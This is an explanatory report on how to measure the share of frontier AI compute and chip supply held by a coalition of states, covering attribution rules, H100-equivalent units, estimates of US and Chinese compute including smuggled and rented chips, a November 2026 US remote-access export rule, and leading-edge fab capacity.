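# Measuring how much of frontier AI a coalition of states covers

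## What it means for a coalition to cover the frontier

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build them by running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks, and firms in about half a dozen states share the work of making those chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls on democracies to build data centres together. Any such coalition needs to know its coverage, the share of frontier AI that its members hold.

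How much of the frontier a coalition covers depends heavily on what one counts. The United States comes closest to holding most of the world's AI chips while making almost none of the memory inside them. Most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to estimates based on customs records in *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, while two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. A coalition without the United States therefore covers little of the frontier measured by chips, but losing South Korea would reduce its coverage most if one counts memory instead. The third memory maker, Micron, is American, so the memory count also depends on whether one credits output to the owner's home state or to the state where the factory stands.

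### From chip design to training run

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American, and China's Huawei design the main AI chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that designers use specialised software from firms such as Synopsys of the United States and Siemens of Germany. Most of the designers own no chip factories and send their designs to a manufacturer.

That manufacturer needs machines that very few firms can build. The hardest to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints patterns finer than a virus onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells it. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make some of the other tools, which lay down thin films and etch them away.

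Once the machines are in place, logic fabrication can start. This is the manufacture of the processor, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the world's AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei is the exception because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium Group study, reports that Huawei has built up some capacity with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC on an older production process.

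AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, to supply data fast enough for the processor to run at full speed. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in one package using a process it calls CoWoS. This advanced packaging is distinct from ordinary chip packaging. The Elcano Royal Institute's survey lists China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico as the main places for packaging and testing chips in general. Using general packaging figures to assess AI chips would therefore credit the wrong states.

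The packaged chip is then built into an accelerator (a circuit board that carries the chip), which goes into a server and then a data centre rack, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Servers are also assembled in Taiwan, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues base their estimate of what tariffs would cost an American data centre on servers from there. The biggest owners of data centres for AI are the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese firms including Alibaba and ByteDance are investing heavily.

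The chain ends with the training run, the long computation in which a developer fits a model to data. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. Developers that carry out large runs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Zhipu in China. They need not own the machines they use. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

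Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* treats the logic die, the memory and the packaging as three inputs that a frontier AI chip cannot do without. Extra capacity in one therefore cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that states outside a coalition have 40% of the world's logic capacity for AI chips, 30% of the packaging and 5% of the memory. If every chip needs the same mix and nobody has a stockpile, the outsiders can finish at most 5% of the world's chips without the coalition, because their output is limited by the step where the coalition is strongest. The coalition, cut off from the outsiders, could make at most 60% of the world's chips, because logic is its weakest step. The average of the coalition's three shares, 75%, measures neither limit.

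### Coverage as a fraction

For any one thing that a coalition might hold, the definition is short:

coverage = the members' combined holdings ÷ the world total

If the members hold 80 units out of 100, coverage is 80%. The formula does not specify four things, and each can change the result even if the membership stays the same.

A coalition's coverage depends partly on what is counted and in what unit. Goujon and colleagues score a bloc they call the G7+ at every layer of the technology that AI depends on. The bloc includes the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The scores run from 0 to 4 and are derived from market shares. In cloud infrastructure, the United States scores 3.1 and all the other members together score 0.0. In semiconductors, the United States scores 0.7 and the others 2.5. The scores average over many products,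 so they don't strictly measure coverage, but averaging hardly explains a reversal of that size. A partner that adds nothing to the bloc's data centres may still be essential to supplying the chips for them.

Even when analysts agree to count chips, the choice of unit affects the result. According to Epoch AI, by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by number but over 66% of the computing power, because its chips are faster than average. Analysts therefore often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak computing rate as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's.

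Coverage also depends on whether one counts the stock of chips already in a state's data centres or the yearly flow of chips that arrive there or leave a factory. The two diverge quickly in an industry that grows this fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace and no chip ever wore out, the latest year's sales would make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the computing power in existence. A state that owned no chips a year ago and has since bought half of the world's output would then have 50% of the flow but only 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, of the stock. After another year of buying half, its share of the stock would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%, or 42%. A coalition needs the stock to know who can train a model today, but the flow is a better guide to who will be able to in two years.

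The attribution rule assigns a chip, a factory, a sale or a training run to a state. It can be based on location, the owner's headquarters, the user or legal reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the legal basis for the first two. Under international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over what its own companies do abroad (the nationality principle). Both claims can apply to the same building, and whether either gives a government control depends on its power to enforce the claim and on the company's cooperation.

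Richardson and colleagues measured how much this matters using 775 data centre projects outside the United States. A count by location gives the United States none of these projects, since all of them are abroad. But companies headquartered in the United States operate 18% of them, and those projects make up 48% of the total value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for computing power. The estimate is rough because the sample includes projects that were only planned, and because 36% of the value belongs to projects with no identifiable operator. Still, only a very large error would bring the 48% close to zero.

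*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) adds the chip vendor's nationality to that of the territory and the owner. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study looked at nine large cloud providers and found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Nine providers can have at most nine home states, so a count by ownership leaves out most of the 33.

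Users are harder to trace. Current US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in data centres outside China. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* excludes these rentals from its estimates because it counts only hardware that physically enters China. The rented chips count as Chinese when classified by user, but not by location or owner.

In an invented world of three states, Avaria hosts 50 units of computing power, Borda 30 and Cestria 20. Companies from Borda own all 30 units at home, 30 of those in Avaria and 10 of those in Cestria, for a total of 70. Local companies own the rest. Borda's companies then rent 20 of their units to developers from Avaria and 15 to developers from Cestria. Although no chips move, the leading state depends on how the units are counted. Avaria leads by location, Borda by ownership, and Avaria again by use.

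| Attribution rule | Avaria | Borda | Cestria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Owner's headquarters | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| User | 40 | 35 | 25 |

Legal reach does not fit into a table of this kind because the states' shares need not add up to 100 percent. Brookings notes that US export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that firms abroad make with American technology. A machine from a foreign factory can therefore fall under the laws of two states at once. If both states belong to the coalition, adding up the members' holdings counts the machine twice and overstates coverage.

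The remaining part of the fraction is the denominator, the world total. For AI hardware, this total is an estimate with limited scope. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the five largest chip designers, goes back to 2022 for Nvidia and to 2024 for some of the others, and records chips when they are delivered, which may be some time before they are used. Such gaps distort coverage little if they affect all states equally, but often they don't. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in its chart of AI computing clusters are a lower bound, since they include only verified systems. Suppose a dataset correctly counts 80 units inside a coalition but only 20 of the 40 outside it. Measured coverage is then 80%, while true coverage is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

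A base can also be complete but too wide, because it includes output that doesn't go into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. The factories that make advanced logic for AI chips also make processors for phones and many other products. A state's share of all advanced logic is therefore a poor guide to its share of the logic in AI chips, while its share of high-bandwidth memory is a fair guide to its share of the memory in them.

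### Threshold, pivotal state and outside capacity

Judging whether a coalition covers enough of the frontier requires a threshold as well as a coverage figure. Where to set the threshold is a separate and harder question. The threshold determines which states are pivotal, meaning that their entry or exit would move the coalition across it.

Suppose Avaria and Borda form a coalition that needs to cover 60% of the frontier. Counted by location, they cover 80%, with 50% in Avaria and 30% in Borda. Neither reaches 60% alone, so each is pivotal and can use that to bargain. Counted by owner's headquarters, they cover 90%, but Borda has 70% and no longer needs Avaria, even though only the counting method has changed. The threshold also affects which states are pivotal. If it is 45% and the count is by location, Avaria is still pivotal but Borda is not.

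Coverage is a ratio, but a training run needs an absolute amount of computing power. Outside capacity is the absolute amount that states outside the coalition can still build or run. For a stock of chips, it equals the world total multiplied by one minus coverage. Counting by location again, Cestria is the only state outside the coalition and has 20 units. If the world total grows 2.5 times and every state keeps its share, the coalition still covers 80%, but Cestria has 50 units, as many as the largest host had before. Cestria may then be able to do a training run that it could not have done a year earlier.

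How much of this matters to a coalition depends on its purpose. A coalition that wants to restrict chip supply must firmly control the yearly output of at least one production step that outsiders cannot replace. It might do this to withhold chips from what *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls an unregulated "compute haven". A coalition that wants to set safety rules for developers must cover everywhere they could train models, including on chips they already have. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, in any country. A coalition that wants to build data centres needs chips too, but also sites, capital and electricity that its members can connect quickly, so no single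 measure of coverage suits all three purposes.

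## Installed AI compute, by location, owner and user

Installed AI compute is the total computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers have already delivered, and it indicates who could train a large model today. The United States has a little over 70% of the world's stock, whether counted by location or by owner. China's share depends much more on how chips are counted. It is just over 5% counting only chips that Chinese companies have legally bought or made, about 10% counting all chips that have ended up in China, and about 14% counting all chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad.

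### A common unit for different chips

China's share depends heavily on whether one counts chips or H100-equivalents. Of the AI chips supplied between 2022 and mid-2026, it received an estimated 18% by number but less than 10% by computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the exact formula for the unit:

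H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

A Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In 8-bit arithmetic, each number takes up eight binary digits. These numbers are less precise than longer ones, but chips process them faster and AI models still work fairly well with them. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate.

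Peak rates are convenient because chipmakers publish them. An analyst who knows how many chips Nvidia, Google and Huawei have sold can add up their peak rates without running the same program on all of them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses peak rates for lack of a better unit, but warns that memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software also affect what a chip can do.

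Counting chips in H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed can misstate their usefulness, as two chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls show. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model for users). The H800 counts as a full H100 because its arithmetic is just as fast, but Nvidia reduced the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips train one model together.

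In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the index as an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens (pieces of words) of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload a GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, matches eight of the older H200s, a far larger difference than in peak 8-bit speed.

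The choice of unit changes how much each generation of chips counts toward the world total. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its inference capacity, with all other chips making up the remaining 27%. If a state has 10% of the world's peak computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, and all its chips are Blackwells, it has about 14.6% of the world's inference capacity (10% × 73/50). If it has a typical mix of other chips and no Blackwells, it has about 5.4% (10% × 27/50).

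China is closer to the first case because its companies can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them, though its H20s would raise its share again somewhat. A state that stops buying chips also loses share faster under the index. In the year to mid-2026, the world's 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 and its inference capacity by a factor of 4.6, so a state that bought nothing that year would have kept 38% of its former share in H100-equivalents but only 22% by the index.

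The index, however, gives only a calculated potential for one kind of work and doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is. In a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. Peak arithmetic is still the more natural measure for a coalition concerned with who can train a frontier model, but the index is better for judging how many copies of a model a state could run.

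### Clusters, customs records and ownership records

Analysts estimate national shares in three ways, and each goes wrong differently.

One way to measure installed AI compute is to list the clusters, or groups of connected AI chips, that researchers can identify from public reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses such a list. Based on this list, Epoch AI reports that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance as of May 2025, and China had 15%. But the list covers only about 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

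The list contains only clusters that somebody announced or discovered, and Chinese companies have reasons to keep quiet about theirs. A random sample of that size would be ample for estimating each country's share, but this list gives only wide bounds without an assumption about what is missing. If it covers 15% of world capacity and three-quarters of that is American, the true American share could be anything from 11%, if all the missing clusters are elsewhere, to 96%, if they are all in the United States.

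Customs records avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone announcing a data centre. For its AI Chip Imports explorer, Epoch AI combined customs data from around the world with data on domestic production. Using this combined data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other states combined, so no single one of them, including Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), can have more than that.

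The yearly figures suggest that the cluster list overstated the American share. Banyan Hill puts the United States' share of new computing power at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Added together, the figures give the United States roughly 65% of all computing power supplied by May 2025, about ten percentage points less than in the cluster list. If the United States keeps receiving 78% of new computing power and sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, its share of the stock will reach about 76% within a year.

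Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by taking the number each vendor has delivered and assigning them to buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

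The 71% figure is a minimum for American ownership because it covers only five companies. Including xAI, another American company that owned most of the chips it used, would add roughly three percentage points.

| Method | Attribution rule | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known clusters | Location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Customs and production records | Location | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
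| Ownership records | Owner's headquarters | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

The three American figures measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. An Amazon data centre in Europe adds to the American share by owner but not by location. Nebius, which is headquartered in the Netherlands, plans a data centre in New Jersey that will do the reverse. The totals can match only if such cases roughly cancel out, and they may not continue to do so.

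Nobody has a comparable worldwide count by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The estimates are uncertain; OpenAI's 90% range runs from about 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
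| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

Together, the five companies used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30 to 40% of the world's stock at the time. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran products such as social media recommendation systems. A coalition that wants to set rules for frontier developers may care more about these five companies' share than about the remaining 60 to 70%.

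The attribution rule must also specify whether to assign users by their own headquarters or by their ultimate parent. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but has an American parent, so the British share of the computing power in the table is about a quarter under the first method and zero under the second.

### The same chips in Malaysia and the Gulf

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses a framework of 137 positions in the AI supply chain to compare where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Companies based in Vietnam hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four.

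For computing power, Malaysia is the most important case of the Vietnamese kind. Its state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, has become a hub for data centres whose customers are probably Chinese. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's records of large data centres to examine sites outside China with links to Chinese tenants, and found that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the computing power at those sites. DayOne runs two of the three, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the other.

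Most of the remaining 6% is in an Oracle data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. The sites in Johor and Batam added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

The Johor chips count as Malaysia's by location, but most would count as China's by user if ChinaTalk is right about the tenants. The evidence for that is good but indirect. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. The owner is whoever bought the servers, which may be the tenant, a cloud company or the operator of the building, so the chips count as Malaysia's by owner only if that buyer is Malaysian.

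The chips at the Batam site count as Indonesian by location and American by owner, and any that Oracle leases to a Chinese company count as Chinese by user. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, a Chinese company, for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern.

Hardware in Malaysia is also hard to count by location, because some of what enters the country doesn't stay. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. An analyst who relies on Malaysian export records would count about $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia when China recorded them as imports.

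In the Gulf, the attribution rule matters mainly for planned capacity. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is to build a five-gigawatt campus there, and US companies are to help operate it. Epoch AI's cluster list names Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, as the owner of a planned one-gigawatt part of the campus and OpenAI as its user. That part will count as Emirati by location but American by owner and user.

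In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, the Saudi company HUMAIN is to own the data centres it is building with Nvidia and AMD chips, so they will be Saudi by both owner and location. US export law will apply to the chips in both Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A coalition that includes the United States but neither Gulf state would therefore cover OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site by owner, but HUMAIN's sites only through US export law.

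### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies buy AI chips legally from foreign vendors, buy them from Chinese makers such as Huawei, smuggle them in, or rent them in data centres abroad. Most disagreement about China's total compute comes from the smuggled and rented chips.

ChinaTalk made two estimates in April 2026. The first added up supply from all four sources and came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Legal foreign purchases are the most certain part of the total, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. These purchases come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents (range 395,000 to 570,000). The H20 makes up three-quarters of these chips by number but slightly less than half of their computing power.

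Smuggling is much harder to estimate. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A simulation for 2025 gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. Adding legal purchases brings the total to about 0.9 million, so the remaining 1.9 million or so must come from domestic chips and rental.

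Nick Corvino based the second estimate on demand. He estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve the models its companies offer, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure. But it doesn't narrow the range much, because two methods that can each be wrong by half or more will sometimes produce the same number by chance. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

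The 2.8 million H100-equivalents are 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI then estimated for the world. They include all the compute that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is and however they obtained it.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. CNAS and ChinaTalk have lower medians, but Epoch AI points out that each median falls well within the others' ranges.

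Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree less about the total than about its parts. If 660,000 is a third of Epoch AI's total for China, that total is about 2 million. ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of its 2.8 million to chips rented abroad, which leaves up to about 1.9 million inside China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, so the two figures are probably estimates of the same quantity.

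Smuggling also explains most of the gap between China's share by owner and its share by location. At the end of 2025 the world's stock was between 15 and 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 660,000 smuggled ones were 3 to 4% of it. Adding them to the 5% that Chinese companies own on paper brings China's share to between 8 and 10%, close to the customs estimate. The world total doesn't change, because vendors had already recorded these chips as sales to other buyers, so correcting for smuggling raises China's share and lowers the combined share of other states by the same amount.

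The ratio between the two leading states varies just as much, with the American share about 7 times China's by location and 14 times by owner. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that assumes the US has roughly 16 times China's training compute. Training compute differs from installed compute because a state can hold chips that it doesn't use for training. As a ratio of installed chips by location, 16 would be far too high.

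The rented portion changes fastest. By November 2026, ChinaTalk had a new model in which rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power, down from more than a third in April. Chinese companies weren't necessarily renting less, since the sites in Johor and Batam grew throughout the year.

The new figures also imply a much larger total. ChinaTalk estimates that the large rented clusters contain about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If that is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April estimate. The world's stock was growing too slowly to explain a doubling in seven months, so part of the increase probably comes from the new estimation model rather than new chips.

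Rented chips make up a fifth of the computing power, but they matter more than that for frontier training. They provide a third of the computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the only clusters ChinaTalk counts as usable for the most advanced models. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, and some are Blackwells. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese companies had used Blackwells for six leading models.

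No outside government can inspect or switch off chips that have been smuggled into China. Chinese developers also rent chips in Johor and Batam, but their access to these depends on the Malaysian or Indonesian government, the owner of the hardware and US export law. If Malaysia joined a coalition, a count by location would include the Johor chips in the coalition's total, but a count by user would exclude them for as long as Chinese developers leased them.

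### What the US rule of November 2026 counts as Chinese use

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, which US rules had generally allowed until then. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries.

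The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre that gives a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk converts this limit to about 760 H100s. The restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

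A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, regardless of where its staff are or where it registered the subsidiary that signs the contract. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers indirect access, so a company cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary. It also covers customers that train or provide models for a company from a restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

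For a user above the limit, the test works out as follows:

| Who uses the chips | Does the rule treat it as Chinese use? |
|---|---|
| A Beijing company that rents in Johor | Yes |
| Its subsidiary in Singapore | Yes, because of the ultimate parent |
| A Singaporean cloud company that passes the chips on to it | Yes |
| A company elsewhere that trains a model for it | Yes |
| The Beijing office of an American company | No |
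| The Beijing company, renting in Virginia | Not at present, according to ChinaTalk |
| The Beijing company, running only a commercial recommender system | Yes, but it needs no licence |

The exemption for recommender systems could be large. ChinaTalk reports that it covers ranking, filtering and suggesting content but not generating it. If DayOne's main customer in Johor is ByteDance, much of the computing power there could belong to a company whose best-known product depends on a recommender system. The same chips can also generate content, so someone must still check what a given chip is used for.

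The limit leaves another gap because it applies only to a single data centre or to linked data centres that share resources or workloads. As worded, it would let a company rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of them needing a licence. That arrangement would be workable for serving many users but poor for training one large model, since the sites couldn't work together.

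The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that starts providing restricted access with chips it already has needs authorisation from BIS, and ChinaTalk reports that existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences. Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are, because US authorities will presume that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't say. The rule therefore extends US coverage by legal reach to computing power in Johor, which is outside US territory and in many cases not held by US companies.

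A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. If the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter only has to report the shipments each month. An exporter could therefore ship a server to Microsoft in Johor without the licence it would need to ship the same server to a Malaysian company there.

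How much the rule lowers China's count by user depends on enforcement. BIS will decide licences case by case and has stated no criteria. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by just over a month by the end of 2028.

Smuggling routes could weaken that effect, since they can also supply data centres that conceal their customers. But there is some evidence that BIS can hold back growth when it chooses to. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips, Chinese by owner and user but Southeast Asian by location, would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool.

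### Planned data centres counted as installed

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a 2025 ranking of countries by AI computing power from the data centre company TRG Datacenters, gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia 7.2 million and China 0.4 million. The ten countries in the ranking add up to 79 million. However, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the leading AI chips ever sold came to just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). TRG's figure for the UAE alone is about one and a half times that total.

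TRG took its data from Epoch AI's cluster list, which includes both existing and planned sites and marks the status of each. TRG appears to have added them all together. Two planned sites account for 22.5 million of the UAE's 23.1 million: the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, listed at 20 million for 2030, and the one-gigawatt Stargate site, listed at 2.5 million for 2029.

The sum is doubtful even as a forecast. The Stargate site is part of the larger campus, so the ranking probably counts it twice. Epoch AI also had no chip numbers for either site. It made an estimate, described in the list as very rough, from the planned power supply and completion date, which meant assuming how efficient chips will be by then.

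The largest planned sites in the list explain the other surprising totals too:

| Country | TRG's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Largest planned sites | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| UAE | 23.1 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

South Korea ranks fourth because of one project, a three-gigawatt data centre planned for 2028. Half of the American total comes from a rumoured Meta campus that the list marks as unlikely. Without these projects, the two countries' totals are still only upper limits on installed compute, since they may include smaller planned sites.

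Comparing the ranking's own figures would have revealed the error. TRG lists about 188,000 AI chips in the UAE, so each would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s to account for the country's listed computing power. Nvidia's B200, one of the best chips of the time, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Most likely, the planned Emirati sites have an entry for computing power but none for the number of chips, so they raised the first total but not the second.

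These figures have still spread to publications such as the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, whose article *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* reports that the ten leading countries control clusters with the computing power of 79 million H100s.

China ranks low partly because Chinese companies and authorities publish little about what they plan to build. A list that mixes plans with existing sites therefore inflates the totals of countries that announce their projects and leaves China's almost unchanged. Federal Reserve staff, using the same data, charted planned clusters separately from existing ones and left China out of the chart of plans because too little information was available.

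By TRG's figures, the United States has 50% of the computing power in the ten countries, and the United States and the UAE together have 79%. The UAE would be pivotal at any threshold between those two shares. Without the large planned sites, the ten countries have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents on the list. The US share then rises to 68%, and China's rises from 0.5% to about 9%.

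## Leading-edge fabrication capacity

Fabrication capacity determines who can add to the stock of installed chips. Taiwan has roughly 85% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and finer, the processes used to make the best AI chips. It had less than half of the capacity across all factories that make chips to order in 2023, and China had the second-largest share.

### From wafers to working chips

A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a chip onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer up. Its capacity is the number of wafers it can start processing each month. Wafers come in different sizes, and a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. OECD's *The chip landscape* converts all capacity to 8-inch equivalents, while most estimates for AI chips use 12-inch wafers. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that SMIC,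 China's top contract chipmaker, can process 1.1 million wafers a month. These are 8-inch equivalents, equal to about 490,000 12-inch wafers, and only a small part of that capacity uses processes suited to AI chips.

Output can be well below capacity. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* reports that the world's foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, used only 73% of their capacity in 2025. But idle capacity on older processes doesn't help AI chip designers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected TSMC to use more than 100% of its 3 nm capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can exceed its nominal limit because it moves some production steps to other fabs.

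Nor does every wafer yield the same number of working chips. Each wafer holds many dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into chips, and the yield is the fraction of them that pass testing. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%. For a chip with one logic die, its method amounts to:

working chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Yield depends on the size of the die as well as on the process. Defects are spread evenly over the wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. Suppose 20% of dies work at 665 mm², about the size of those in Huawei's 910C. On the same process, 38% would work at 400 mm² and 79% at 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor. Huawei shrank the dies of its next AI chip to about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. A state may therefore have enough advanced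 capacity to supply its phone makers but get few large AI chips from the same wafers.

### What a process name means

A name such as "3 nm" identifies a generation of manufacturing technology and is no longer a measurement of anything on the chip. The OECD notes that below about 16 nm, progress has come more from new transistor designs than from simply shrinking transistors, and that marketing has influenced the names. Within one company's range, a smaller number still generally means a newer process that packs transistors more densely, but the numbers are a poor guide for comparing processes from different companies.

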